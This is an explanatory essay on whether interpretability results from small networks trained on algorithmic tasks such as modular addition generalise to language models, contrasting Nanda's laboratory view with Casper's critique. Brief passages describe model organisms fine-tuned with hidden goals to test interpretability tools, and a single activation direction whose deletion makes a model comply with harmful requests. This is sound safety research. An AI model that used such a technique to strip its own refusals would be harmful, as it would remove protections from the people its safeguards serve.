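# Do interpretability findings on known algorithmic tasks generalise to methods and theory?

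## Known algorithmic tasks and one network read in full

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation that its weights and activations carry out. Much of their most detailed work concerns very small networks trained on tasks such as addition modulo a prime, multiplication in a group or matching brackets. An explicit rule defines each of these known algorithmic tasks, so a researcher can work out the correct output for any input and knows how often each input occurs. For a few such networks, researchers have described the learned procedure down to the role of most individual neurons. No comparable description exists for a large language model, and researchers disagree about whether the results from small networks help to produce one. Those results might supply methods that work on other networks or a general theory of how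 deep learning works, or they might remain isolated case studies.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input into an output through successive layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear steps. The intermediate values are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

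Training starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. Part of the data, the held-out test set, is not used in training. A network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers use the test set to check whether it has learned the rule.

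Nobody writes the procedure that a trained network follows. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Reverse-engineering a network means recovering that procedure from the weights and activations, in a form that a person could follow with pencil and paper. Many procedures give the same outputs, so a plausible explanation can still be wrong. The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network actually computes. Researchers usually check this by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove or overwrite a component and observe the effect on behaviour. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the network into another to see what those activations cause.

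### Rule, data and mechanism

"Known" can refer here to the rule that defines the task, the distribution of the data, or the mechanism inside the network. For a language model trained on internet text (a natural model), researchers know none of the three. No one can write down the rule that determines the next word of an arbitrary sentence, or say how probable every possible sentence is.

Modular addition is at the opposite extreme in both rule and data. The whole task is a finite table, which for modulus 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, all equally frequent, and anyone can fill them in. Group multiplication is a wider family of such tasks. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third, a neutral element, and an inverse for every element. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one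 after the other, and the order matters. The numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 also form a group, so *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) treats modular addition as a special case of its task, which is to predict the product of two group elements.

Sorting shows that the task and the training data don't determine which algorithm a network learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to sort sequences of random integers, with 16 different integers per sequence in most experiments. They kept the order of the training data fixed and varied only the random starting weights. All the networks they compared sorted perfectly at the training length, but they had learned two different algorithms. When the researchers removed the second attention layer,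 which retrieves information from earlier in the sequence a second time, some networks still sorted perfectly and the others' scores dropped to almost zero.

The networks that needed both layers also sorted sequences longer than any in training. The others did not, and even at short lengths they failed on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, which random sampling almost never produces. Because Gatmiry and colleagues knew the data distribution, they could identify inputs that were rare in training, test the networks on them, and find the difference that did not show up in the accuracy figures.

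With balanced brackets, a researcher knows the correct intermediate quantities as well as the inputs and outputs. At every position in a string such as ([{}]), the rule determines how many brackets are open and which opening bracket the next closing one must match. There is also a textbook solution for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes this solution as a hand-written design in which the first layer computes the nesting depth and the second uses depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

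A trained network need not work that way. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, decoded an estimate of depth from their networks' activations (it had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth on the harder versions of the task), but deleting the directions that carried it did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a link picked at random. Further interventions suggested that depth and distance help to steer that link. Still, someone who had found depth in the activations and concluded that the network used the textbook algorithm would have misjudged what it depends on.

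A mechanism is known in the strict sense only when somebody built the network to contain it. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that turns a short human-readable program directly into the weights of a transformer. Their sorting program counts, for every number in the list, how many others are smaller. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves it there. Because the mechanism is known in advance, such a network is useful as an answer key for interpretability methods. However, the compiler reserves separate dimensions for every variable of the program, which trained networks rarely do, and Lindner and colleagues say that their models are not necessarily realistic.

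A network that researchers have reverse-engineered after ordinary training is a third option, between a trained black box and a compiled program. The best-known example is a small transformer for addition modulo 113.

### How the network adds

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way, with 113 positions instead of 12.

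Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. Its input has three symbols, or tokens: the number a, the number b and an equals sign. An embedding table replaces each token with a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where it passes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Finally, the network gives each of the 113 possible answers c a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest score. The network has roughly 226,000 weights.

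They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and held out the other 8,939. The network fitted its training pairs almost at once, but its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, then climbed to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher first came across it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation. This section covers the finished network rather than the causes of grokking. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reran the published weights and found that the network answered all 12,769 pairs correctly.

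Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles, adds the angles, and converts the result back into a number. They call the procedure Fourier multiplication, and it has four steps.

**Embedding.** The network places each input number a on five circles, one for each of the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, a sits at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). This pair is a Fourier feature with period 113/k. At k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 would go round the circle once, in order. At k = 14, they go round fourteen times, so a and a + 8 land almost on the same spot.

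**Combination.** Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the result:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

If a + b exceeds 113, the angle has gone past a whole number of turns and ends up where it should, so the wrap-around needs no extra step. These formulas are awkward for a neural network because they multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, while most of the network only adds. Attention provides a way to multiply, since a head multiplies what it reads by a factor that depends on the input. Two of the four heads approximately compute such products, at one frequency each. The other two mainly amplify the embeddings, and the neurons do the rest of the combining.

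**Comparison with each candidate.** For every possible answer c the network computes

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

which amounts to turning the combined angle back by c and checking how close it comes to zero. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input, they can sit in the output weights as constants. This step needs only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition.

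**Summation.** The output layer adds up the results for the different frequencies. In the idealised form of the algorithm, the score of c is proportional to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

where p is the modulus and the sum runs over the frequencies in use. A cosine is never larger than 1, and it equals 1 at angle zero. When c is the correct answer, every term in the sum reaches that maximum together. In the trained network the five frequencies have somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same.

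### The same sum by hand

With a smaller modulus, such as p = 7, adding a = 5 and b = 4 gives 9, and 9 modulo 7 is 2.

With frequency 1, the number 5 is at 5/7 of a full turn and 4 is at 4/7. Adding them gives 9/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 2/7, the position of 2. The candidate c = 2 therefore scores cos(0) = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 are one seventh of a turn away and score cos(2π/7) = 0.62. The correct answer scores highest, but not by much. The table adds frequencies 2 and 3.

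| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer does well at one frequency and badly at the others. The lead of the right answer grows from 0.38 to 3.5.

All wrong answers tie at exactly −0.5 because of a general property of the waves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, states that the waves, averaged over all p frequencies from 0 to p − 1, equal one for the right answer and zero for any other. For p = 7, the seven cosines of a wrong answer must therefore add up to zero. Frequency 0 always contributes 1, and frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat the values of 3, 2 and 1. So 1 plus twice the sum in the table is zero, and the sum is −0.5.

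A single frequency would work much less well at p = 113 than at p = 7. The highest-scoring wrong answer would score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the correct answer's score of 1. To produce a confident answer from such a small gap, a network would need very large weights, which the training procedure penalised.

A wrong answer that scores high at one of the network's frequencies scores lower at another. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both of these frequencies but low at frequency 52. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. Using all 56 distinct frequencies would separate the answers better, but five are evidently enough.

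### The evidence for this reading

The training set-up does not require circles, since the embedding is a table of free numbers that could have held any pattern or none. Nanda and colleagues took its Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of values into waves of different frequencies. An arbitrary table would be spread over all 56 frequencies, but this one had appreciable strength at only six, five of which the later parts of the network used. The attention patterns and neuron activations were also periodic.

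Periodic weights are only suggestive, because they could be a by-product, like the readable depth in the bracket networks. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked at how the parts connect. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting them left a remainder with less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The neurons' activity along these directions matched the quantities in the trigonometric formulas, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. At the output, a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency.

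The ablations carry the most weight, because they test what the network relies on:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies improved the network and cut its loss by 70%. Whatever else the scores contained was noise as far as the task was concerned.
- Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27. Uniform guessing among 113 answers gives 4.73.
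- Replacing the 433 neurons by their fitted formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Four more training runs from other random starting points gave the same algorithm at other frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one run, 40, 44 and 53 in another. (Later work has put forward rival readings of networks trained on this task.)

Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, which is fair, but the claim goes a little too far if applied to the network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the analysis establishes what goes into and comes out of the layer of neurons, but not how several hundred units, each of which only cuts off negative values, together produce a smooth trigonometric function. Checking that they do so meant running the layer on every possible input, which is feasible for 12,769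 pairs but not for most tasks of practical interest.

Yip and colleagues gave the missing explanation for a closely related network, one with fixed attention and the modulus 59. In their reading, the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. This let them bound the layer's error from its weights, without going through the inputs.

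Fuentes and colleagues found a different gap, in the original network itself. The ideal algorithm multiplies complex numbers, an operation that rotates and scales a small circle around one of its inputs but leaves it a circle. They nudged the embeddings away from their trained values and measured how the network's version of the operation changes such a circle. It typically turns the circle into an ellipse about twice as long as it is wide, and in some regions it flips the orientation. This doesn't cause any wrong answers, because the nudged inputs never occur in practice. But the formula describes the network less accurately around the points the task tests than at those points.

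### Three claims of transfer

Even with these reservations, few trained networks have been explained so completely. The value of this explanation beyond addition modulo 113 depends on what is supposed to transfer. A transfer claim is a claim that a mechanism, method or theory obtained on one network or task also applies to others. Each of the three needs separate evidence, because the ablations that exposed the circles and cosines could work well on language models even if no language model contains circles or cosines.

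A mechanism generalises if other networks contain the same circuit, meaning the same identified computation in some subset of their components, or a recognisable relative of it. Chughtai and colleagues examine this as the universality hypothesis, which holds that different models learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. They generalised the circle algorithm from modular addition to any finite group by replacing rotations with matrices. They think that insights from small models will transfer to the models in actual use if universality holds, and that the field should turn to automated techniques that work directly on those models if it fails.

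The claim that methods generalise is that a procedure that finds the right explanation where researchers can check it should also find the right one where they cannot. Candidate procedures include Fourier analysis of weights, ablation, patching and automated circuit search. Researchers can test them on compiled networks like those of Lindner and colleagues. The work on modulo 113 is weak evidence that methods transfer easily, because Nanda and colleagues say that it took a great deal of manual effort and that the measures they built to track training are specific to small networks on this one task.

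**Theory.** The third claim is about why training produces such a mechanism and whether the same reasons apply elsewhere. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that in a simplified two-layer network, frequencies compete inside each neuron during training. The frequency whose random initial weights give it the best combination of strength and alignment outgrows the others exponentially. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the corresponding question for groups. Explanations of grokking are also theoretical claims, and more ambitious ones when applied to networks that were never trained on modular addition.

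## The view that known tasks are a laboratory for methods and theory

Researchers who treat known tasks as a laboratory expect small networks to be useful for testing methods and as simple cases of phenomena that are hard to understand in large networks. They could be right even if language models don't contain the circuit for addition modulo 113. Interpretability researchers have mostly argued that small networks are useful for methods, and theorists of deep learning that they are useful for theory.

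### Nanda's four steps

Neel Nanda, the first author of the modulo 113 study, regards algorithmic tasks as interpretability with the difficulty turned down. The network is tiny and does one job, whereas a language model has to learn everything about language. To anyone facing a phenomenon that nobody understands, he recommends four steps:

1. **Simplify.** Find a minimal setting that still shows the phenomenon and is complex enough to be interesting.
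2. **Reverse-engineer.** Work out what the resulting network does, in as much detail as possible.
3. **Extrapolate.** Decide which findings should hold more broadly. If possible, turn them into automated tests that detect the same circuit, or parts of it, in other networks.
4. **Verify.** Check other instances of the phenomenon, such as larger networks, different tasks, new random starting weights or earlier stages of the same training run.

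Nanda drew this recipe from his own work on grokking, a late jump in test accuracy that other researchers had already reported on several small tasks. He reduced the set-up to a one-layer network and reverse-engineered the algorithm it learned. He could then measure how much the network used that algorithm at each point in training, and found that its use grew gradually while test accuracy still looked flat.

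In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalled that the circle algorithm also covered subtraction, multiplication and division, but not rearrangements of five objects, another task from the original grokking work. That gap led Chughtai and colleagues to generalise the algorithm to groups. By the time of the interview, other researchers had written a rebuttal, which Nanda had not yet studied, and he said his team might have misread the algorithm. So experts can disagree about the mechanism even on a task with a complete answer table.

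### Checking a method where the answer is known

When an explanation of a circuit in a language model passes a validation method, nobody can check whether the explanation is correct, because the true mechanism is unknown. Nanda therefore argues that researchers can judge a validation method far more easily on a problem they already understand. His example is causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swap should not change the network's behaviour. On a network with a known mechanism, a researcher can test whether the procedure distinguishes a correct explanation from a deliberately wrong one.

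Work on the board game Othello shows a different use of known answers. Researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves and wanted to know whether it tracked the state of the board. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from the network's activations. Linear probes, which look for a direction in the activations, failed to distinguish black pieces from white ones, while more complicated probes succeeded. This seemed to count against the common working assumption that networks represent features as directions. Nanda told The Inside View that linear probes worked once he used them to test whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This distinction is more useful to the network because it predicts moves for both sides.

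The labels had been at fault. Because the sequence of moves determines the state of the board exactly, Nanda could relabel every position and try again. Someone who probes a language model for honesty, for example, has no comparable way to find out that the labels are wrong.

Researchers have since applied the idea of a known answer to large models. They fine-tune a language model, called a model organism, to have a particular behaviour, such as a hidden goal. They then test whether interpretability methods help people who haven't been told about the behaviour to discover it. The researchers know the behaviour but not the computation behind it, so they can check a method's findings less fully than they could with a compiled network.

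*How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that testing interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to show a known behaviour, is informative only if the organisms resemble deployed models closely enough. The paper compares organisms that show the trained-in behaviour at similar rates but differ enormously in their ability to hold a conversation, and warns that results from a damaged organism may not generalise. It found that organisms' scores on broader quality checks correlated with how well the tools recovered their behaviours. If a tool's results can depend on how the test model was fine-tuned, results from a one-layer network for modular addition need at least as much caution.

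### Nanda's reservations

Nanda has never been an unqualified supporter of this programme. Even while recommending algorithmic tasks to newcomers, he said that he was less excited about them than about some other kinds of open problem. He guessed that none of the Fourier part of his own result would generalise to other problems, because modular addition is a weird task, but that some of the insights and the underlying mindset would. (The guess was too pessimistic in at least one respect, since researchers later found Fourier features in language models that do addition.)

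Nanda was blunter in a later review of his first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022). He wrote that the work's main value was to prove that reverse-engineering a trained network is possible at all. He called the techniques "super specific" to modular addition and not very useful on real models, and thought that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is. He considered algorithmic interpretability "largely played out", except for work on small networks that capture some property of real models that researchers care about.

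That exception leaves a narrower version of the laboratory view. A researcher can start from a specific question about language models and build a small network suited to studying it, or pick a small network that resembles language models in general and study it as thoroughly as possible. Nanda saw studying the Othello network as a bet on the second approach. He came to think that his grokking work was not very relevant to language models.

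Nanda's favourite evidence for studying small networks is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If a document has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the head attends to the word that followed "Ada" last time and predicts "Lovelace". Nanda and his then colleagues at Anthropic found these heads in a two-layer network, then in models of up to 13 billion parameters. He later saw them in a 70-billion-parameter model and told The Inside View that this was one of the best vindications so far of studying toy models.

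It is less clear that this result vindicates the use of known algorithmic tasks. The two-layer network was small, but it was a language model, so nobody knew the full rule behind its data. The copying, however, follows an explicit rule. Language models apply it even to random tokens with some repetition added, so researchers can test this behaviour much as they would test an algorithmic task.

### Solvable models in physics and in deep learning

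Theorists have reached a similar position. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. The theory would use the architecture, data, task and learning rule to predict measurable properties of training and of the trained network. All four inputs are observable, and Simon and colleagues think the difficulty is that millions of weights interact as they change.

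Physicists handle complexity partly by studying simple systems they can solve exactly. The hydrogen atom can be solved exactly because it has only one electron, and physicists use it to build intuition about atoms that cannot. Simon and colleagues want solvable networks to serve the same purpose by revealing phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic ones. They add that any complete theory of deep learning will have to cover the solvable cases anyway.

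One of their main examples is the deep linear network, a network without the nonlinear steps. The smallest version has two weights in a row, a and b, so that an input x produces the output abx. Suppose the correct output is sx, where s is a fixed number, and the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then ½(s − ab)². Training in very small steps changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If the two weights start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

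du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. u grows slowly while it is small, then faster, and levels off as it approaches s. A larger linear network learns several components of different strengths s, and with suitable data and starting weights, each component follows its own curve. If every component starts at 0.01, one with strength 4 is half learned at time 0.75. By then a component with strength 1 has reached only 0.04, and it is not half learned until time 2.3.

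The network thus learns the strongest parts of the task first, in steps that can look sudden. Experiments can test whether larger networks do the same. Simon and colleagues report that this behaviour closely resembles that of nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

A linear network, however, can't solve modular addition. Known algorithmic tasks like this one are among the few settings in which theorists can analyse networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs. Simon and colleagues list modular arithmetic as one of several such settings, but concede that each captures only part of nonlinear learning and that no framework yet unites them.

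They also want interpretability researchers to supply theorists with phenomena to explain. Much classical theory relied on highly simplified assumptions about data, whereas interpretability research starts from the structure of the data and shows what a network has made of it. By their account, three such findings have already prompted theoretical work:

- the emergence of induction heads
- the role of Fourier features in algebraic tasks
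- the way the geometry of features reflects correlations in the data.

Only the Fourier features clearly come from known algorithmic tasks. Theoretical work could in turn show when interpretability's working assumptions hold, such as the assumptions that features are directions and that a circuit sits in an identifiable subset of components.

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of one part can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. They are replying to sceptics who object that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. Their best example is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Its best value normally shifts as networks get wider. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to rescale the weights and updates so that this value stays nearly constant. Engineers can now tune the learning rate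 on a small network and use it on a large one.

This is a case of theory transferring from idealised networks to practical ones, but engineers can use it to decide how to train a network, not to predict which algorithm the network will learn. Learning mechanics as a whole aims mainly at coarse statistics. Simon and colleagues expect the theory that fits realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. A one-layer network trained on part of a table of 12,769 sums could well be such a case, which would make it a poor place to look for the general theory.

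### What has to be true

The laboratory argument works only if small networks share the relevant causes with large ones. They do share a training procedure and often an architecture. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different starting weights, architectures and even data often develop similar representations, and that the similarity increases as networks grow and improve, although the result depends on how one measures similarity. Nanda told The Inside View that he expected learned algorithms to be fairly universal, but that nobody had checked very hard and he didn't know what would change in a network a hundred times larger. This premise is at issue in the disputes over whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm and whether language models reuse mechanisms from small networks. It is also at issue in the disputes over methods for finding circuits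 and features, since a method that works on a small network can fail on a language model just because the language model stores information differently.

Researchers also have to isolate those causes. Simplifying a network may remove the cause they are looking for, or produce a similar effect for a different reason. Grokking is an obvious worry. In his review of Nanda and Lieberum, Nanda describes it as a fragile state that needs the right settings and a lot of repetition. With a little more or less data, the network generalises or memorises straight away. The dispute over whether the explanation of grokking holds beyond modular arithmetic is therefore about whether its causes have been isolated. The attempt to derive learned algorithms from training is also relevant, because a proof has to state which ingredients it uses.

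Finally, researchers have to carry out the verification, and critics can fairly object that they often skip it. Nanda makes the same complaint in his interview with The Inside View, where he describes researchers who form "beautiful, elegant hypotheses" on toy models, and detailed proposals that include no step for checking whether the same thing happens in real language models. He calls this a crucial mistake.

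Defenders of the laboratory view can answer that this is a bad habit rather than a flaw in the strategy, and that researchers can plan the check before they start. Nanda has suggested one way, which is to start from a circuit already found in a language model. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a circuit of about 25 attention heads for sentences that name two people and then describe one of them handing something over. The circuit supplies the other person's name as the recipient. Researchers could train a tiny network on a bare version of this task, with only the names, and see whether it learns the same algorithm. If it doesn't, they learn that this toy model is misleading before they rely on it.

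Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since come to require checks of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how the team moved from complete reverse-engineering to problems in current models after disappointing progress. Its researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for an objective task that would validate what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they move on.

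That is stricter than the original fourth step. A researcher could satisfy "verify" by retraining the same small network from new starting points, as Nanda and colleagues did for modulo 113. Those runs are good evidence that the circle algorithm was not an accident of one training run, but they provide no evidence about language models.

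## The view that results on known tasks stay narrow case studies

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that success on small networks with known tasks is weak evidence that interpretability will work where it is needed. He did not dispute the results, and he granted that the work on arithmetic modulo 113 left little doubt about how that network operates. He objected that researchers had removed the hard part of the problem when they chose the task.

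### Casper's argument

Casper first criticises the choice of task. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he calls much of the field's work "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his lost keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. The papers he criticised gave no reason for choosing their tasks and didn't argue that the tasks mattered for safety, so a reader cannot tell how many others the researchers might have tried and dropped. If one network in ten is tidy enough to explain and a team publishes on that one, its success gives no information about the other nine. Some researchers have since taken precautions. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) tests interpretability methods on four tasks, two that researchers had studied extensively and two chosen because they had not.

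Convenient tasks also have simple programs, which makes the mechanism easy to guess. In the forum post *EIS V* (2023), Casper divides reverse-engineering into generating a hypothesis about what the network does and testing it. He thinks testing may not be that difficult, and that causal scrubbing goes some way towards it. Generating hypotheses is harder, because it amounts to writing a program that explains the network. This problem is called program synthesis when it starts from a system's inputs and outputs, and language translation when it starts from the system's structure. Both were hard when Casper wrote. Even translating Python into Java, two languages people can read, was only partly automatic and needed many hand-written rules.

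Casper takes his next premise from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that nobody should use deep learning on a problem if a person can easily write a program for it. On this view, neural networks are worth using only on problems for which no simple program is available. Casper therefore expects that when an advanced system behaves harmfully, the circuitry responsible will not be simple either.

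This is the weakest premise, because it holds for a task as a whole but much less for its parts. Nobody can write a program that does everything a language model does, but short programs can do some of the parts, such as adding numbers and copying names. Some behaviour that matters for safety can also be controlled in a simple way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites its own finding that a single direction in a language model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request, and that deleting this direction makes it comply. But knowing which direction to delete does not explain how the model recognises a harmful request, and Casper could fairly say that explaining this remains the hard part.

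If all this is right, researchers who explain toy networks by hand never practise the step that will decide whether the approach works. In *EIS V*, Casper compares them to people who solve toy program-synthesis problems by hand and hope to learn how to automate program synthesis. He concludes that the field can become very useful in practice only by automating hypothesis generation.

Casper also warns against deleting parts of a network until only those needed for a task remain and then calling the remainder a mechanism. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can "train" a network with random weights just by deleting the weights that hurt its performance. The remaining network can do the task, but finding it doesn't explain how any trained network does it. In a reply to a commenter, Casper made the narrower point that a subnetwork may behave differently in isolation than inside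 the full network.

### The reply from the history of science

One commenter on *EIS V* objected that solving toy problems in science has often led to theories that helped with real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms in depth can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. The commenter thought the comparison with program synthesis might hold, but found it far from obvious.

Casper had "no qualms" about the history, but answered that toy problems in interpretability are a different and easier kind of problem, because a person can supply the program. He also argued that toy work should at some point lead to tools that are competitive in engineering, and saw no clear trend toward this after six years of research on circuits. He found the appeal to unpredictable benefits a little hand-wavy, and doubted that such benefits would favour safety in particular.

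As of 2023, nobody had established that the relevant causes are the same in a one-layer network and a language model, as they are in hydrogen and heavier atoms. The commenter could therefore reasonably hope that the work would prove useful, but could not count on it.

Another point against Casper's claim about engineering comes from Potts (2025), who notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to the transformer. This is a practical benefit of work on small networks, though less clearly of work on known tasks.

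Casper told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the field needs a mix of basic science and engineering. He objected to the proportions but never wanted toy work to stop. Another commenter, replying to his later retrospective, defended toy problems because they take few resources, are open to more people and help isolate one difficulty at a time. The commenter added that any solution that fails on larger models can be discarded. Casper replied only by pointing to his earlier criticism. The commenter's argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone testing the solutions on larger models.

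### Two networks with secret rules

Casper also offered a test in which others could not pick the task they had to explain. He trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged people to recover the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge and, with a reservation, the second, both in May 2023. Heimersheim published the solutions under his forum name, StefanHex (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*.

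The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Its labels matched the secret rule on 95.58% of test images. Casper gave one picture, a handwritten 1, as a hint.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied the 200 neurons just before the output. They compressed each image's activations into the two numbers that captured most of the variation, and plotted them. The points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. They then generated the images that excited each neuron most. By their count, 48 neurons detected the shape of a 1, 31 detected its photographic negative and 121 did nothing. The hint picture sat at the far end of one arm of the V, and its negative matched the other.

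So the network assigned class 1 to anything that strongly resembled the picture or its negative, and class 0 to everything else. Casper's rule added up the differences in brightness between an image and the picture, pixel by pixel. A small or large total meant class 1, and a medium total meant class 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had measured resemblance by multiplying matching pixels, but the two measures are nearly equivalent. If x is the image, t is the picture, brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel of t is pure black or white, then

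Σ|xᵢ − tᵢ| = Σtᵢ − 2Σxᵢ(tᵢ − ½)

The first term on the right is the same for every image, so a medium distance means a medium value of the last sum, which is the quantity they used.

Their criterion reproduced 96.2% of the network's labels. When they held the detectors for the 1 at their lowest activation, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the 1 and barely worse on images resembling the negative. Doing the same to the other group had the opposite effect. In a causal scrubbing test, 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same.

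For the second challenge Casper adapted Nanda's code for modulo 113. A one-layer transformer received two numbers x and y between 0 and 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it labelled 97.27% of the others correctly. His rule computed a score, starting from zero:

1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, add the remainder and subtract 5.
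4. If y is less than 133 − x and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.

A negative score means label 0, and any other score means label 1. The pair (43, 50) scores −0.5 and is labelled 0, while (44, 50) scores 1.5 and is labelled 1. On a grid of all the pairs, the rule produces irregular stripes and regions with curved edges.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that attention did little. When they fixed every head's attention at its average, 92.9% of the answers stayed the same. In this simplified network, the activations that reach the MLP are a sum of one contribution from x and one from y, and only two directions in them mattered much. The network in effect stored four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, and answered 1 when

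a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t

for two fixed thresholds s and t. The MLP supplied the "and". These four lists reproduced 91.5% of the original network's labels. With attention working normally, the same two directions were enough to recover 97.4%. Causal scrubbing again preserved about 94% of performance.

Nothing in the lists corresponds to a square root or a remainder after division by 8. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the shapes on the grid and interpolated between its training examples. They argued that recovering Casper's rule was intractable because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk".

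### Do networks learn programs?

The challenges count against one part of Casper's argument. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn generated correct hypotheses about networks they had not chosen, in roughly 24 working hours per challenge. Casper had expected the challenges to take longer to solve, and several others who tried them got stuck. He regretted giving the hint for the image classifier because one person used it to find the rule without any mechanistic interpretability, but he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. However, both networks were tiny, and Casper called the challenges "completely toy".

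Casper counts the image classifier as a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, because the network had developed a coherent solution even though nobody had selected the network for that. He sees the transformer as a warning that studying convenient tasks encourages belief in "program induction", his term for networks finding a short program behind their data. If most networks interpolate instead, researchers should not expect to find anything like the circle algorithm in them. He adds that some theory of very wide networks also supports the interpolation view.

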